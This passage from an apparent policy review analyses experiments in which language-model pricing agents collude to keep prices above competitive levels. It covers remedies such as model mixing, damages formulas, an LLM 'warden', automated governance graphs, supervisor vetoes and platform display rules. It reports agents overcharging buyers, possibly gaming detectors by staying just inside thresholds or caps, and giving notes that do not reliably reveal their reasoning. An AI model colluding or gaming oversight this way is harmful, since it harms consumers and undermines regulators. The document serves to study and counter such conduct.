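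Differences in model size hardly lowered prices. When a 32-billion-parameter agent faced a 14-billion-parameter one, prices ended 21% above the Nash level, compared with 22% for two large models, though they took more than twice as long to settle. In the run reported in detail, the larger model changed its price less often, and Keppo and colleagues describe it as a leader that the smaller one learned to follow. The larger model settled at 1.75 and the smaller one at 1.80, prices at which the larger would earn about 34.3 and the smaller 30.0. The description of the larger model as a leader is based on one run and the agents' written reasons. The experiments did not include a pair of 14-billion-parameter models, which would show whether the larger model pulled the price up.

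### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient sellers, and report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level. For that level they use 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers, regardless of how many sellers are in the market. They conclude that five sellers do not sustain collusion. The table instead uses benchmarks calculated from the demand formula for each number of sellers.

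| Sellers | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Above the Nash price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 1.370 | 2.000 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.632 | 1.331 | 2.054 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.514 | 1.312 | 2.097 | 15% | 0.26 |

Measured this way, five sellers still overcharged by 15%, and four overcharged by about as much as two. The 15% is based on the lowest of the five prices in period 1,000, so the average overcharge must have been higher. At a steady price of 1.632, four sellers would keep about 57% of the extra profit a monopolist could earn. Buyers were still better off with four or five sellers than with two, because they paid less and had more products to choose from. But additional competitors would bring part of that gain in any market.

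Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price, 2.00. They may have found the most profitable price together, or they may just have chosen a round number. One agent gave as its reason that 2.00 matched what the others charged. When tested as the only seller, the same model had settled at 1.82, so its price hardly fell when one rival was added and rose when a second was added.

Markets with more sellers also took longer to settle, and those with four took 542 periods on average. At one price change an hour, that is about three weeks, so the delay alone would not protect buyers for long. Having four sellers does not always lower prices either. In Lee's markets, four Claude agents charged 1.91 on average and earned substantially more than the competitive profit in all 20 runs.

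### Markets that mix language models

Lee's main experiment tested whether mixing providers lowers prices. It used Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each market had four sellers. In the four unmixed markets, all sellers used the same model. Lee also tested every pair of models, with two sellers using each, and a market in which each seller used a different model. Lee ran each market 20 times. For each mixed market, the last column gives the average profit gain of the unmixed markets that used the same models.

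| Models in the market | Average price | Profit gain | Profit gain without mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less profitable than unmixed ones. Mixed markets with two Gemini sellers were more profitable than the unmixed average, and the other mixtures were less profitable. Lee traces this difference to the opening prices. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 periods, after which both models mostly stopped reacting, even to a rival that had just undercut them. Prices therefore tended to settle at a higher level in markets where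 they had started higher.

The market with all four models provides the best evidence that mixing models reduces collusion. Half of its runs ended near the Nash level, although three ended near monopoly profits. It is the only mixture whose effect remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and this holds on only one of Lee's two tests. For two-seller markets, Lee cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who paired models from three providers and found that mixed pairs colluded about as much as matched ones.

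Bichler and colleagues mixed agents with different set-ups rather than different providers, and they also found no simple pattern. In the market where the cheapest seller takes all, one Gemini agent with the full record and one with summaries kept prices near the maximum. Adding a third agent of either kind brought prices down to about the competitive level. But when all the agents had the full record, prices averaged 0.26 with three agents and stayed at the ceiling of 0.36 with four. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

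### Whether a rule could require diversity

Keppo and colleagues suggest that policymakers could encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithm. But Lee's results show that simply requiring firms to use different model suppliers could raise prices. In a market of four DeepSeek sellers, the average price was 1.51. If two of them had switched to Gemini to comply, buyers would have paid about 1.82.

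A regulator could instead approve particular combinations of models, but it would have to test them in advance and again whenever a provider released a new model. It also could not rely on the supplier's name alone, because Bichler and colleagues got both monopoly and near-competitive prices from the same model by changing the information it received and how it answered.

Firms may not choose a mixture of models that helps buyers. In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, the DeepSeek sellers charged six cents less and captured 87% of the extra monopoly profit, while the Gemini sellers captured 59%. If both Gemini sellers switched to DeepSeek, all four sellers would capture only about 24%. The Gemini sellers therefore have reason not to switch, and buyers keep paying the higher price.

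Forcing agents to change partners from time to time could also help, because Q-learners coordinated badly with unfamiliar partners. It would probably work less well with language models, because they don't start with a rule learned from one particular partner. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, patient pairs of language models reached a stable high price within about 195 periods of first meeting.

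Merger control is a more practical starting point, because authorities already review how mergers change competition. Keppo and colleagues propose that authorities also check whether a merger would give formerly separate firms the same pricing objectives. An authority could also examine whether a merger between software suppliers would leave most sellers in a market with one pricing agent. Blocking such a merger would preserve the existing variety of agents without prescribing a mixture, though in Lee's markets an existing mixture could be among the most expensive for buyers.

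## Experiments with penalties, vetoes and published sanctions

A rule about which models may compete would need fresh tests whenever a provider released a new model. Penalties avoid this problem because firms can use any model, prompt and data, but earn less if they overcharge. Penalties help only if the agents respond to the lost profit, and experiments have had mixed results on whether they do. Prices fell close to the competitive level when Garra deducted money from the sellers' profits by a fixed formula, but barely changed when Riemer and colleagues let a language model decide the fines.

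### Three remedies in the same market

Garra tested three remedies in the standard duopoly, with DeepSeek-V3.1 agents setting both sellers' prices: a warning, a deduction from profit and the addition of a third seller. He ran each remedy seven times under P1, the prompt that repeated the point about profit, and seven times under P2, the prompt that mentioned undercutting. Each run lasted 300 periods, and the results cover the last 50.

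The agents were warned that an antitrust regulator monitored the market and that sustained high prices could lead to penalties, but no penalty ever followed. For the deduction, Garra subtracted "expected damages" from each seller's profit before the agent saw the figure, without telling the agent. The third seller was a program that picked a random price close to 1.47 in every period.

| Remedy | Price (P1) | Collusion index (P1) | Runs above Nash (P1) | Price (P2) | Collusion index (P2) | Runs above Nash (P2) |
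|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 | −0.166 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 | −0.044 | 4 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 | −0.091 | 2 of 7 |
| Third seller | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 | 1.290 | −0.571 | 0 of 7 |

The prices are those of the two language-model sellers. The last row uses Nash and monopoly prices recalculated for a market that includes the third seller.

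Under P1, every remedy lowered the average price. The warning cut the collusion index by more than half, but six of the seven runs still ended above the Nash price. Under P2, the average price was already below Nash, and it was slightly higher with the warning and with the damages. With only seven runs, those increases may be due to chance.

The falls under P1 are uncertain too. Garra's significance tests compare P1 with P2 under each remedy, but a regulator would want to compare each remedy with the unregulated market. If a remedy had no effect, a difference as large as that between all seven runs above Nash and three of seven would arise by chance about 7% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Garra also reports that the gap between the two prompts was no longer significant under any remedy. But a test on seven runs can easily miss a real gap, and with the warning, P1 agents still charged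 13 cents more than P2 agents. Garra calls the estimates exploratory.

### How the damages work

Garra's regulator reduces a seller's profit $\pi$ to

$$\pi-\phi X,$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of detection in that period and $X$ is the seller's accumulated overcharge. The regulator deducts this expected amount every period instead of imposing a large fine at random. The probability of detection is

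$$\phi = 0.02+0.8\,\max(0,\ \bar z-0.2)+0.5\,\Delta z.$$

Here $\bar z$ is the market's average collusion index over the last 25 periods, and $\Delta z$ is the rise in the index since the previous period, or zero if it fell. The probability is zero before period 25 and never exceeds 1. The accumulated overcharge is

$$X_t = 0.9\,X_{t-1}+0.15\,\max(0,\ p_t-1.473)\,q_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the seller's price and $q_t$ the number of units it sells. Old overcharges fade by a tenth each period. A seller that overcharges by the same amount for a long time builds up a stock of 1.5 times its overcharge per period.

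If both sellers hold the monopoly price of 1.925, each overcharges its customers by about 16.5 per period, and its stock settles at 24.8. The probability of detection is then 0.66, and the regulator deducts 16.3 from each seller's profit of 33.75. The seller keeps 17.4, less than the 22.3 it would earn under competition. The table gives the same calculation for other steady prices.

| Price both sellers hold | Profit before damages | Damages | Profit after damages |
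|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash) | 22.3 | 0 | 22.3 |
| 1.60 | 27.2 | 0.7 | 26.5 |
| 1.65 | 28.9 | 2.1 | 26.9 |
| 1.70 | 30.4 | 3.9 | 26.5 |
| 1.80 | 32.7 | 8.8 | 23.9 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 33.75 | 16.3 | 17.4 |

Two sellers who coordinated well would therefore earn the most by charging about 1.65 rather than returning to the Nash price. Each would earn a fifth more than under competition, even after damages. Garra's P1 agents averaged 1.508, so they cut prices further than the damages formula gave them reason to. A model that is better at finding the most profitable price might charge more.

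Prices also differed widely between runs around the average of 1.508. If every run had settled at that price, the damages would have taken about 0.2% of profit. They took 4.7% over the last 50 periods, so prices must have been well above the average in some runs and below the Nash price in others.

### Fines and damages

Garra took the idea from a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages lower a cartel's price but fixed fines alone do not. According to Garra, the price falls further when the authority claims a larger multiple of the overcharge or is more likely to detect the cartel.

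In the standard duopoly, a flat fine leaves the most profitable joint price at 1.925. If the sellers instead expect to repay half of their overcharge, their best joint price falls to about 1.82, because they keep only half of each extra cent per unit but still lose just as many customers. If they expect to repay the whole overcharge, the Nash price is the best they can do, since charging more would lose customers and earn nothing extra per unit.

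Garra did not test this distinction, because he did not try a fixed fine. In his formula, the probability of detection also rises with the price, so even a fixed fine would cost sellers more on average at higher prices. An experiment with the same detection rule and a fixed fine would show how much the damages themselves contribute.

### What the agents made of the deduction

Garra searched the agents' notes for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that any agent had noticed a regulator. One agent charged 1.70 while its rival charged 1.69, recorded a profit of 26.16 and blamed the poor result on the rival's lower price. By the demand formula, its sales had earned 29.9, and the damages had reduced this by 3.7. The agent had its cost, price and sales figures, so it could have worked out that money was missing.

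The price can therefore fall even when the agent misunderstands the reason. This helps a regulator, but it makes the result harder to generalize to other models, because an agent that blames its rival might lower its price to win back customers or might try to get the rival to raise its price.

The agents' notes don't clearly support Garra's claim that damages made price wars less prominent in their thinking. He counts 1,610 sentences about price wars without a remedy, 503 with the warning, 670 with damages and 160 with the third seller. But the count without a remedy appears to cover all 42 of his unregulated runs, including those at other price scales, while each remedy had only 14 runs. If so, the agents wrote about 38 such sentences per run without a remedy, 36 with the warning, 48 with damages and 11 with the third seller, and only the third seller reduced the number substantially.

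### Why the third seller is hard to interpret

The third seller drew its price from between 1.43 and 1.52, so it was not designed to undercut the market. It still had the largest effect of the three remedies, partly because any new seller adds ordinary competition. Adding it lowers the Nash price for the two language-model agents from 1.473 to 1.389 and their best joint price from 1.925 to 1.563, so even an agent that had never coordinated with anyone would lower its price.

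Ordinary competition cannot explain the whole drop, since the P1 price fell by 40 cents and the Nash price by only 8. The third seller may have caused the rest by disrupting coordination between the two agents. The agents' prices followed each other in the unregulated P1 market but hardly did so with the third seller present, which is some evidence for this.

The third seller also reduced the agents' gain from coordinating. By the demand formula, moving together from the Nash price to the joint optimum raises the two agents' profits by only about 12% with three sellers, compared with 51% in the duopoly. The experiment therefore combines stronger competition, a smaller reward for coordination and a rival that never follows a price increase.

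The last of these may matter a lot. When Keppo and colleagues added a third patient language model to their market, prices rose to 2.00. They used a different DeepSeek model from Garra's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a third seller helps buyers more if it does not respond to the others. Replacing Garra's random seller with a third DeepSeek-V3.1 agent would test this directly.

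To copy this remedy, a regulator would need a real firm with products to sell, because posting prices alone would not be enough. As Garra points out, that is a much larger intervention than monitoring or penalising existing sellers.

### A language model that sets the fines

Riemer and colleagues gave the regulator's job to a "warden", a copy of the same small DeepSeek model that set the sellers' prices. The warden saw the prices and profits of both sellers and chose a fine for each. Its prompt made low long-run prices the top priority, but also instructed it to fine the firms as little as possible, with minimal effect on their profitability.

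The researchers tried the warden with two and three sellers and with three versions of the sellers' prompt. They adjusted demand in the three-seller market so that its Nash and monopoly prices stayed close to the duopoly's. Each row of the table compares 20 runs with the warden to 20 without it.

| Sellers' prompt | Sellers | Price without and with warden | Profit gain without and with warden | Share of profit fined |
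|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 2 | 1.669 → 1.641 | 0.442 → 0.393 | 4.2% |
| Maximise profit | 3 | 1.551 → 1.629 | 0.154 → 0.308 | 2.8% |
| Hint that cooperation pays | 2 | 1.660 → 1.691 | 0.323 → 0.465 | 4.8% |
| Hint that cooperation pays | 3 | 1.684 → 1.611 | 0.418 → 0.281 | 5.4% |
| Order to collude | 2 | 1.782 → 1.736 | 0.611 → 0.559 | 4.1% |
| Order to collude | 3 | 1.832 → 1.864 | 0.642 → 0.748 | 2.8% |

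Prices fell in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three. Most of the changes were well within their margins of error. The clearest change, an increase with three sellers and the plain profit prompt, only just exceeded its margin.

Garra's damages also took less than 5% of profit by the end, yet prices in his market were much lower, so the small size of the fines doesn't by itself explain the high prices. The two penalties differed in how they changed with the price. Under Garra's formula, two sellers at a steady 1.70 lose 13% of their profit, and two at the monopoly price lose 48%. The warden took about the same share from sellers told to collude as from sellers given the plain prompt, even though those told to collude charged more.

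A fine that always takes the same share of profit gives a seller no reason to change its price. If a seller keeps 96% of whatever it earns, the price that earns the most before the fine also earns the most after it. To lower prices, the fine has to take a larger share when the overcharge is larger.

The warden may also have done badly for other reasons. Its instructions discouraged heavy fines, and the model was probably not good at choosing fines, since it had trouble working out which price best served a simple goal. Riemer and colleagues did not test a more capable model as warden or remove the instruction to be lenient. Their result is good evidence against leaving fines to a small model with vague instructions, but it is little evidence about penalties in general.

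### Published rules with automatic sanctions

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave the regulator no such discretion. They wrote its rules into a public file, which they call a governance graph. The file lists the states a firm can be in, such as "warning" or "fined", and the evidence that moves a firm between them. One program checks the market record against fixed thresholds, without using a language model. Another applies only the sanctions in the file and records every step in a permanent log.

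Their market differs from the standard duopoly because firms choose quantities instead of prices. Two firms each make two products, up to 100 units in total per round, and the price of a product falls as their combined output of it rises. Each firm can make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs are reversed. The firms can collude by dividing the market, with each making only its cheaper product.

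The setting comes from an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024). With the demand figures that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues quote from it, a competing firm makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to produce and 27 of the other. Both products sell for 63.33, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If the firms instead divide the market and restrict output, each makes 60 units of one product, sells them for 70 and earns 1,800.

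The researchers scored each run by how far it departed from the competitive pattern on two measures. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares in a product. The last column expresses the specialisation thresholds as the share of a firm's output that goes to its main product.

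| Tier | Rise above the competitive level | Main product's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | None in either measure | Up to 64% |
| 1, mild | Any rise below the next thresholds | Above 64% |
| 2, moderate | Specialisation over 25% or concentration over 15% | Above 67% |
| 3, strong | Specialisation over 75% or concentration over 50%, or both over 50% and 30% | Above 74% |
| 4, severe | Specialisation over 150% or concentration over 80%, or both over 100% and 50% | Above 84% |

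The sanctions become harsher if the pattern continues:

- A warning is a public notice and costs nothing.
- A fine takes 35% of the round's profit at first, then 75% and finally 100%, with a minimum of 200.
- A suspension forces the firm to produce nothing for a fixed time, for example five rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expire, and two rounds of good behaviour earn a firm a credit that lowers its fine by one step. The program gives no relief while concentration stays above 0.65, which in a two-firm market means one firm makes more than about 77% of a product.

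According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, sanctions deter market division if the probability that it triggers a sanction, multiplied by the loss from that sanction, is at least as large as the extra profit from dividing the market. In this example, that extra profit is 356 per firm and round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so it deters a firm that expects to pay it at least 57% of the time. A 100% fine deters a firm that expects to pay it at least 20% of the time.

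### How far the graph reduced collusion

The experiments used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with each of the others. The six pairings had 15 runs each under every set of rules. For comparison, the researchers ran markets with no governance and markets in which the prompt contained a "constitution". The constitution prohibited coordination, market division and artificial limits on output, and warned that a regulator might be watching, but violations brought no sanctions.

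| Result over 90 runs | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Both firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Severe collusion fell under the graph by far too much to be chance, and the average tier fell in all six pairings. The written prohibition produced no reliable improvement. With it, the average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. The effect of an antitrust instruction depended on the model, as it did when agents set prices.

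The program sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. In those 81 runs, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round. The threat of punishment was therefore not enough by itself, and the results mostly show how firms behaved after the program had started to punish them.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Every round, each agent received a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice to diversify across products to return to good standing. The written prohibition also listed market division as an offence, but agents under it were not notified when they were committing the offence or given specific advice after each round. The published comparison does not include a market with the same notices but no fines, which would separate the two effects.

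### Whether buyers gained

A lower tier means less specialisation, but not necessarily lower prices. In Lin and colleagues' original experiment, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe it, firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, which is severe collusion by the definitions above. Yet the total supply of each product is then 85 units, more than the 73 under competition, and the price is 57.50, below the competitive price of 63.33.

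The profit figures raise the same doubt. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report a "profit excess" of 26.6 without governance. This figure matches a comparison of the two firms' profit over the whole run with their competitive profit in a single round, about 2,889. If it was calculated this way, the ungoverned firms earned more than competing firms would have only if a run lasted 27 rounds or fewer, whereas Lin and colleagues' runs lasted 50.

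Riemer and colleagues comment that profits stayed above the competitive level even under the governance graph. If they based this on the profit-excess figures, those figures do not establish it. Total profit fell under the graph, but the fines may explain part of the fall, so it does not show that prices came down.

The firms may also have learned to satisfy the detector, because the program checks for specialisation and concentration, which the tiers also measure. The researchers chose the fines and credits partly by how well they reduced severe tiers in earlier trials, although they collected new runs for the final comparison. They acknowledge that firms might learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds. The study provides strong evidence that automatic, escalating sanctions can change what language-model firms do, but finding out whether they can lower prices requires a test with price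 as the outcome.

### Blocking a price before it takes effect

A regulator could also step in before customers see the price. *Oversight is Not Compliance*, a 2026 workshop paper by Meiri Anto and Juan Vazquez, compares three levels of supervision in a repeated pricing duopoly: the supervisor only records the agent's price, asks the agent once to revise it, or vetoes it.

With Claude Sonnet 4, the veto brought prices down to the competitive level. With DeepSeek-Chat V3, the request for a revision brought them below that level. With GPT-5.4 mini, prices stayed above it under every kind of supervision. Anto and Vazquez estimate that the veto lowered their index of overpricing by 0.89 and that the request for a revision lowered it by 0.46.

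They trace the differences to how the models understood the rule. One model tended to price lower than the supervisor's cap required, one stayed just within the cap, and one treated the lower price as its own discovery about the market. The agents' notes, public explanations and formal disclosures did not reliably show which of these was happening.

If an agent stays just below a cap and still overcharges, the cap was above the competitive price. A lower cap would prevent this agent from overcharging, but only if the supervisor knew where to set it. A cap that is too high may even give sellers a price to coordinate on.

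The request for a revision is weak for a different reason, because it relies on the agent to choose a better price, much as a sentence about antitrust in the prompt does. If the agent overreacts, as the DeepSeek model did, the seller has a reason to avoid that model.

### Visible rules and quick feedback

Agents can respond to a penalty without being told about it. Garra never mentioned the damages to his agents, and prices still fell. But an agent that doesn't know the rule has to learn it from its profits, and Garra's formula makes that difficult. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told their agents which patterns the regulator watched for and whether it was penalising them, and specialisation fell too.

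Suppose two sellers have held the monopoly price for a long time and both cut it to 1.50. Their profit after damages first falls from 17.4 to 9.3, because they still pay for the earlier overcharge. They don't earn more than before the cut until the seventh period, and their profit eventually rises to 23.4. An agent that tried the lower price for a few periods could easily conclude that it was a mistake. A notice that the damages would soon shrink might prevent that.

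A seller that cuts its price alone sees a benefit immediately because it wins customers from its rival. This may be why the damages worked even though the agents did not understand them. The formula would probably be less effective with agents that move their prices together, which are the agents a regulator would worry about most.

Predictability should help for the same reason. The governance graph always applies the same steps to the same evidence, while the warden chose new fines each time. But the experiments also differ in their models, markets and fine sizes, so they cannot show how much predictability matters. A cleaner test would fine the same agents in the same market the same average amount, once by a published formula and once at random.

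Garra deducts the damages in the same period that the agent sets its price, whereas a court would award them long afterwards. They would never appear in the agent's sales records unless the firm estimated its future liability and subtracted it from the profit figures. A firm that expected to escape detection would have little reason to do so.

### What the regulator has to know

The regulator in Garra's simulation knows the exact Nash and monopoly prices because Garra wrote the demand formula. A real authority would have to estimate them from costs and customer behaviour, and errors in either direction would matter. If it estimated the Nash price at 1.60 instead of 1.473, sellers could charge 1.60 without paying damages, and their most profitable joint price under the damages rule would rise from about 1.65 to 1.71.

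Underestimating the competitive price punishes sellers who compete. Suppose the cost of each unit rises from 1 to 1.20 and the authority does not notice. The competitive price rises to about 1.65, but the formula still treats everything above 1.473 as an overcharge. Two honest competitors would lose about a tenth of their profit. They might delay justified price increases or leave the market.

Cartel law could not currently impose these damages, because they depend only on the price and cartel law requires proof of an agreement. A legislator who wanted to allow them would have to decide how large an error to tolerate before a firm pays. Garra's formula allows for small errors by keeping the probability of detection at 2% until the average price is a fifth of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, or about 9 cents above the Nash price in his market. The cost increase in the example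 raises the competitive price by twice that amount.

The governance graph needs less information once it is running, because an authority can observe market shares without knowing firms' costs. Its designers still used the competitive and monopoly outcomes to set the thresholds. In real markets, firms also specialise for innocent reasons, such as lower costs or a better product, and fining them for it could lead them to produce goods that their rivals make more cheaply.

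## Platform rules tested on simpler pricing algorithms

An authority that penalises overcharging has to estimate the competitive price. A marketplace such as Amazon needs less information to put downward pressure on prices, because it can compare sellers' posted prices and decide which sellers its visitors see. Researchers have mostly tested such display rules on Q-learning sellers. A Q-learner starts with no knowledge of markets and builds a table of how profitable each price is by trying prices at random over many thousands of periods. A language model has already learned a good deal about competition in training, and it can read and reason about the platform's rule.

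### Showing buyers only the cheapest seller

In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2020), Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest simulated two display rules in the standard duopoly, running each setting 1,000 times. The figures below come from that working paper. *Econometrica* published a revised version in 2023.

Under the simpler rule, the platform shows visitors only the cheapest seller and picks one at random if prices are equal. Sellers who care only about the current period would undercut each other until the price reached cost. Patient sellers can avoid this by charging the same high price and splitting the visitors through the platform's random choice. With two sellers, this requires a patience of at least 0.5, compared with 0.39 without the rule. The simulated sellers had a patience of 0.95.

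Buyers also lose variety. Economists measure buyers' benefit by consumer surplus, the value they place on what they buy minus what they pay. In this market it comes to

$$\mu\,\ln\Big(\sum_{j\ \text{shown}} e^{(a-p_j)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}\Big)$$

per visitor. If the platform hides one of two equally priced products, the other has to become cheaper by $\mu\ln 2$ to leave buyers as well off as before. That is 0.17 in the standard duopoly, where $\mu=0.25$, but only 0.035 when the products are close substitutes with $\mu=0.05$.

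This explains why the rule helped consumers in one simulated market and hurt them in the other. In the standard duopoly, Q-learners charged 1.682 without a rule. Showing only the cheaper seller lowered the price by 7%, or about 0.12. That was too little to make up for the lost choice, so consumer surplus fell by about 7%. With close substitutes, the price fell by about 0.14, four times what was needed to make up for the lost choice, and consumer surplus rose by 35%.

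### A lasting reward for cutting the price

The dynamic rule makes a price cut pay for longer:

1. In the first period, the platform shows only the cheapest seller.
2. That seller keeps the display slot as long as it does not raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a fixed margin, 0.30 in most of the simulations.
3. If it breaks either condition, the slot goes to the cheapest seller in that period, which then gets the same protection.

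Under the demand formula, a seller that has the slot to itself earns its highest profit, 55.2 per period, at a price of 1.80. Two colluding sellers can therefore earn at most 27.6 each per period on average. If one of them charges slightly less than 1.80 at the start, it wins the slot and earns about 55 in that period. It can then cut its price to 1.30 and keep the slot permanently, because a rival would have to sell below its cost of 1.00 to take it away. At 1.30 it earns 28.3 per period, which is more than its share from colluding. The rival cannot punish it, so collusion fails however patient the sellers are.

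| Products | Rule | Visitors shown one seller | Change in price | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ($\mu=0.25$) | Cheapest seller | 100% | −7% | −7% |
| Standard ($\mu=0.25$) | Dynamic | 96% | −18% | +25% |
| Close substitutes ($\mu=0.05$) | Cheapest seller | 100% | −8% | +35% |
| Close substitutes ($\mu=0.05$) | Dynamic | 99% | −15% | +75% |

The rows for the dynamic rule show its best results. In the standard duopoly, the rule brought the price to about 1.38, below the Nash price of 1.473. Even so, buyers would have been better off if both products had been displayed at the Nash price. By the formula, that would have raised consumer surplus by about 36%.

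The gains also depended on how the algorithms learned. They shrank sharply when every visitor saw only one seller, probably because the hidden seller sold nothing at almost any price it tried and so had nothing to learn from. When Johnson and colleagues let the algorithms record who held the slot, the best gain in the standard duopoly doubled to 50% and this problem disappeared. The researchers also tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, with 70% of visitors seeing one seller. The dynamic rule raised consumer surplus in 68% of them and the simpler rule in 13%. With three sellers, the figures were 98% and 0%. When patience was set to 0.99, the dynamic rule no longer helped buyers, although in theory it works at any level of patience.

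Giving one seller the slot indefinitely is hard on the others. In a supplement to the published article, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) prove that the platform can reopen the slot at random moments and still push the price down to cost, if the protective margin is large enough and the reopenings are rare enough. They also give a condition under which the rule works with several sellers on display. With the standard duopoly's demand figures, a platform displaying just two sellers would meet that condition only if the market had almost 6,000 sellers. A smaller market might be enough in practice, but the proof does not cover it.

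### Letting software find the rule

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) used a reinforcement-learning program to search for a better rule. The program sets a threshold based on the posted prices and displays every seller at or below it, so buyers can keep their choice of products. For each candidate rule, two Q-learning sellers adapted for 50,000 periods. The researchers then stopped the sellers' learning and experimentation and scored the rule by consumer surplus over 30 more periods.

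In all ten runs, the program found rules under which both sellers stayed on display and charged the lowest available price above cost. By the demand formula, that price is 1.24 and each seller earns 11.6, about half of its competitive profit. Buyers did better under these rules than under either of Johnson and colleagues' rules.

The platform had to keep a rule fixed while the sellers adapted to it, and judge the rule only afterwards. When the platform's program learned alongside the sellers and collected its reward in every period, it did no better than the dynamic rule. It also failed when the rule varied at random while the sellers were adapting, because they could not work out which prices the rule favoured.

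Real sellers may start experimenting again at any time. Brero and colleagues imitated this by restarting each seller's experimentation at random moments, about once every 50,000 periods, and the program still found rules close to the best possible. But they paused the experimentation while scoring each rule and measured the final results in separate runs without restarts. The platform can evidently learn good rules despite the restarts, but prices might still rise whenever sellers start experimenting again.

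Changes in cost caused more problems. A fixed threshold that worked at a cost of 1 left buyers with nothing to buy when the cost rose to 1.38 or 1.67. A threshold that depended on the posted prices worked much better once the researchers added random prices to the training.

The program learned without access to the sellers' internal tables, which Brero and colleagues call learning "in the wild". It needed 50 million pricing periods, which would take about 5,700 years at one price change an hour. A platform would therefore have to train its rule on simulated sellers and rely on real sellers behaving similarly.

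The measured effect of a platform rule can depend heavily on the details of the simulation. Johnson and colleagues found that showing only the cheapest seller harmed buyers in the standard duopoly, but Brero and colleagues later found that it helped them. The most obvious difference is that sellers chose from fifteen prices in Johnson and colleagues' simulation and from five in Brero and colleagues'.

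In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (*Management Science*, 2023), Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin tested an earlier learning regulator in a simulated electricity market. According to Brero and colleagues, who cite the 2020 version, the regulator program failed to stop collusion and left welfare lower than collusion had. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* cites the article among the evidence that the way an algorithm explores can change the prices it reaches. If so, a rule that works by changing which prices Q-learners try may have little effect on sellers that explore differently.

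### Sellers with hidden costs

*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022, revised October 2026) made the platform's task harder. Both sellers had a cost of either 1.0 or 1.5, and the platform could see only their prices. The paper compared learned rules with two simpler ones. One was a fixed price cap of 1.55. The other displayed sellers whose prices were within a limit, which was set at the lower of the two posted prices but kept between 1.31 and 1.55. Under this second rule, sellers gain from undercutting each other until they reach 1.31, and below that both stay on display.

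| Rule | Consumer surplus at cost 1.0 | At cost 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Bounded undercutting | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Learned, mean of 25 runs | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Learned, median of 25 runs | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |

With a fixed cap of 1.55, sellers with a cost of 1.0 charged exactly the cap, which is above their Nash price. Learned rules beat the cap by 8.4% on average, but five of the 25 training runs went wrong, and the average was below that of the researchers' hand-written bounded rule.

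The low prices reduced the sellers' profits. At a cost of 1.5 and a price of 1.55, the demand formula gives each seller a profit of 2.3 per period, compared with about 15 under ordinary competition. Real sellers with rent and wages to pay might leave the market, which the simulated sellers could not do.

### What should carry over to language models

None of these works reports testing a display rule on language-model sellers, so any prediction of how the rules would affect such sellers has to rest on why each rule worked on simpler algorithms. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether their learned rules would work even on other learning algorithms.

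A price threshold is the rule most likely to work on language models, because a seller hidden for pricing above it sells nothing, however it chose its price. But language models could settle at the threshold, as the Q-learners did at 1.55, and could do so in the first period if the platform published the threshold.

The dynamic rule might work better on language models than on Q-learners. A Q-learner has to learn by trial and error that a small price cut wins the slot and that a price of 1.30 defends it, while a language model could work this out from a description of the rule. The improvement when Q-learners could track the slot is consistent with this, and Johnson and colleagues advise platforms to explain their rules to sellers. But the model would have to reason well enough to see that, under the dynamic rule, it would be a mistake to avoid a price cut for fear of a price war. An agent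 that missed this would keep its price high.

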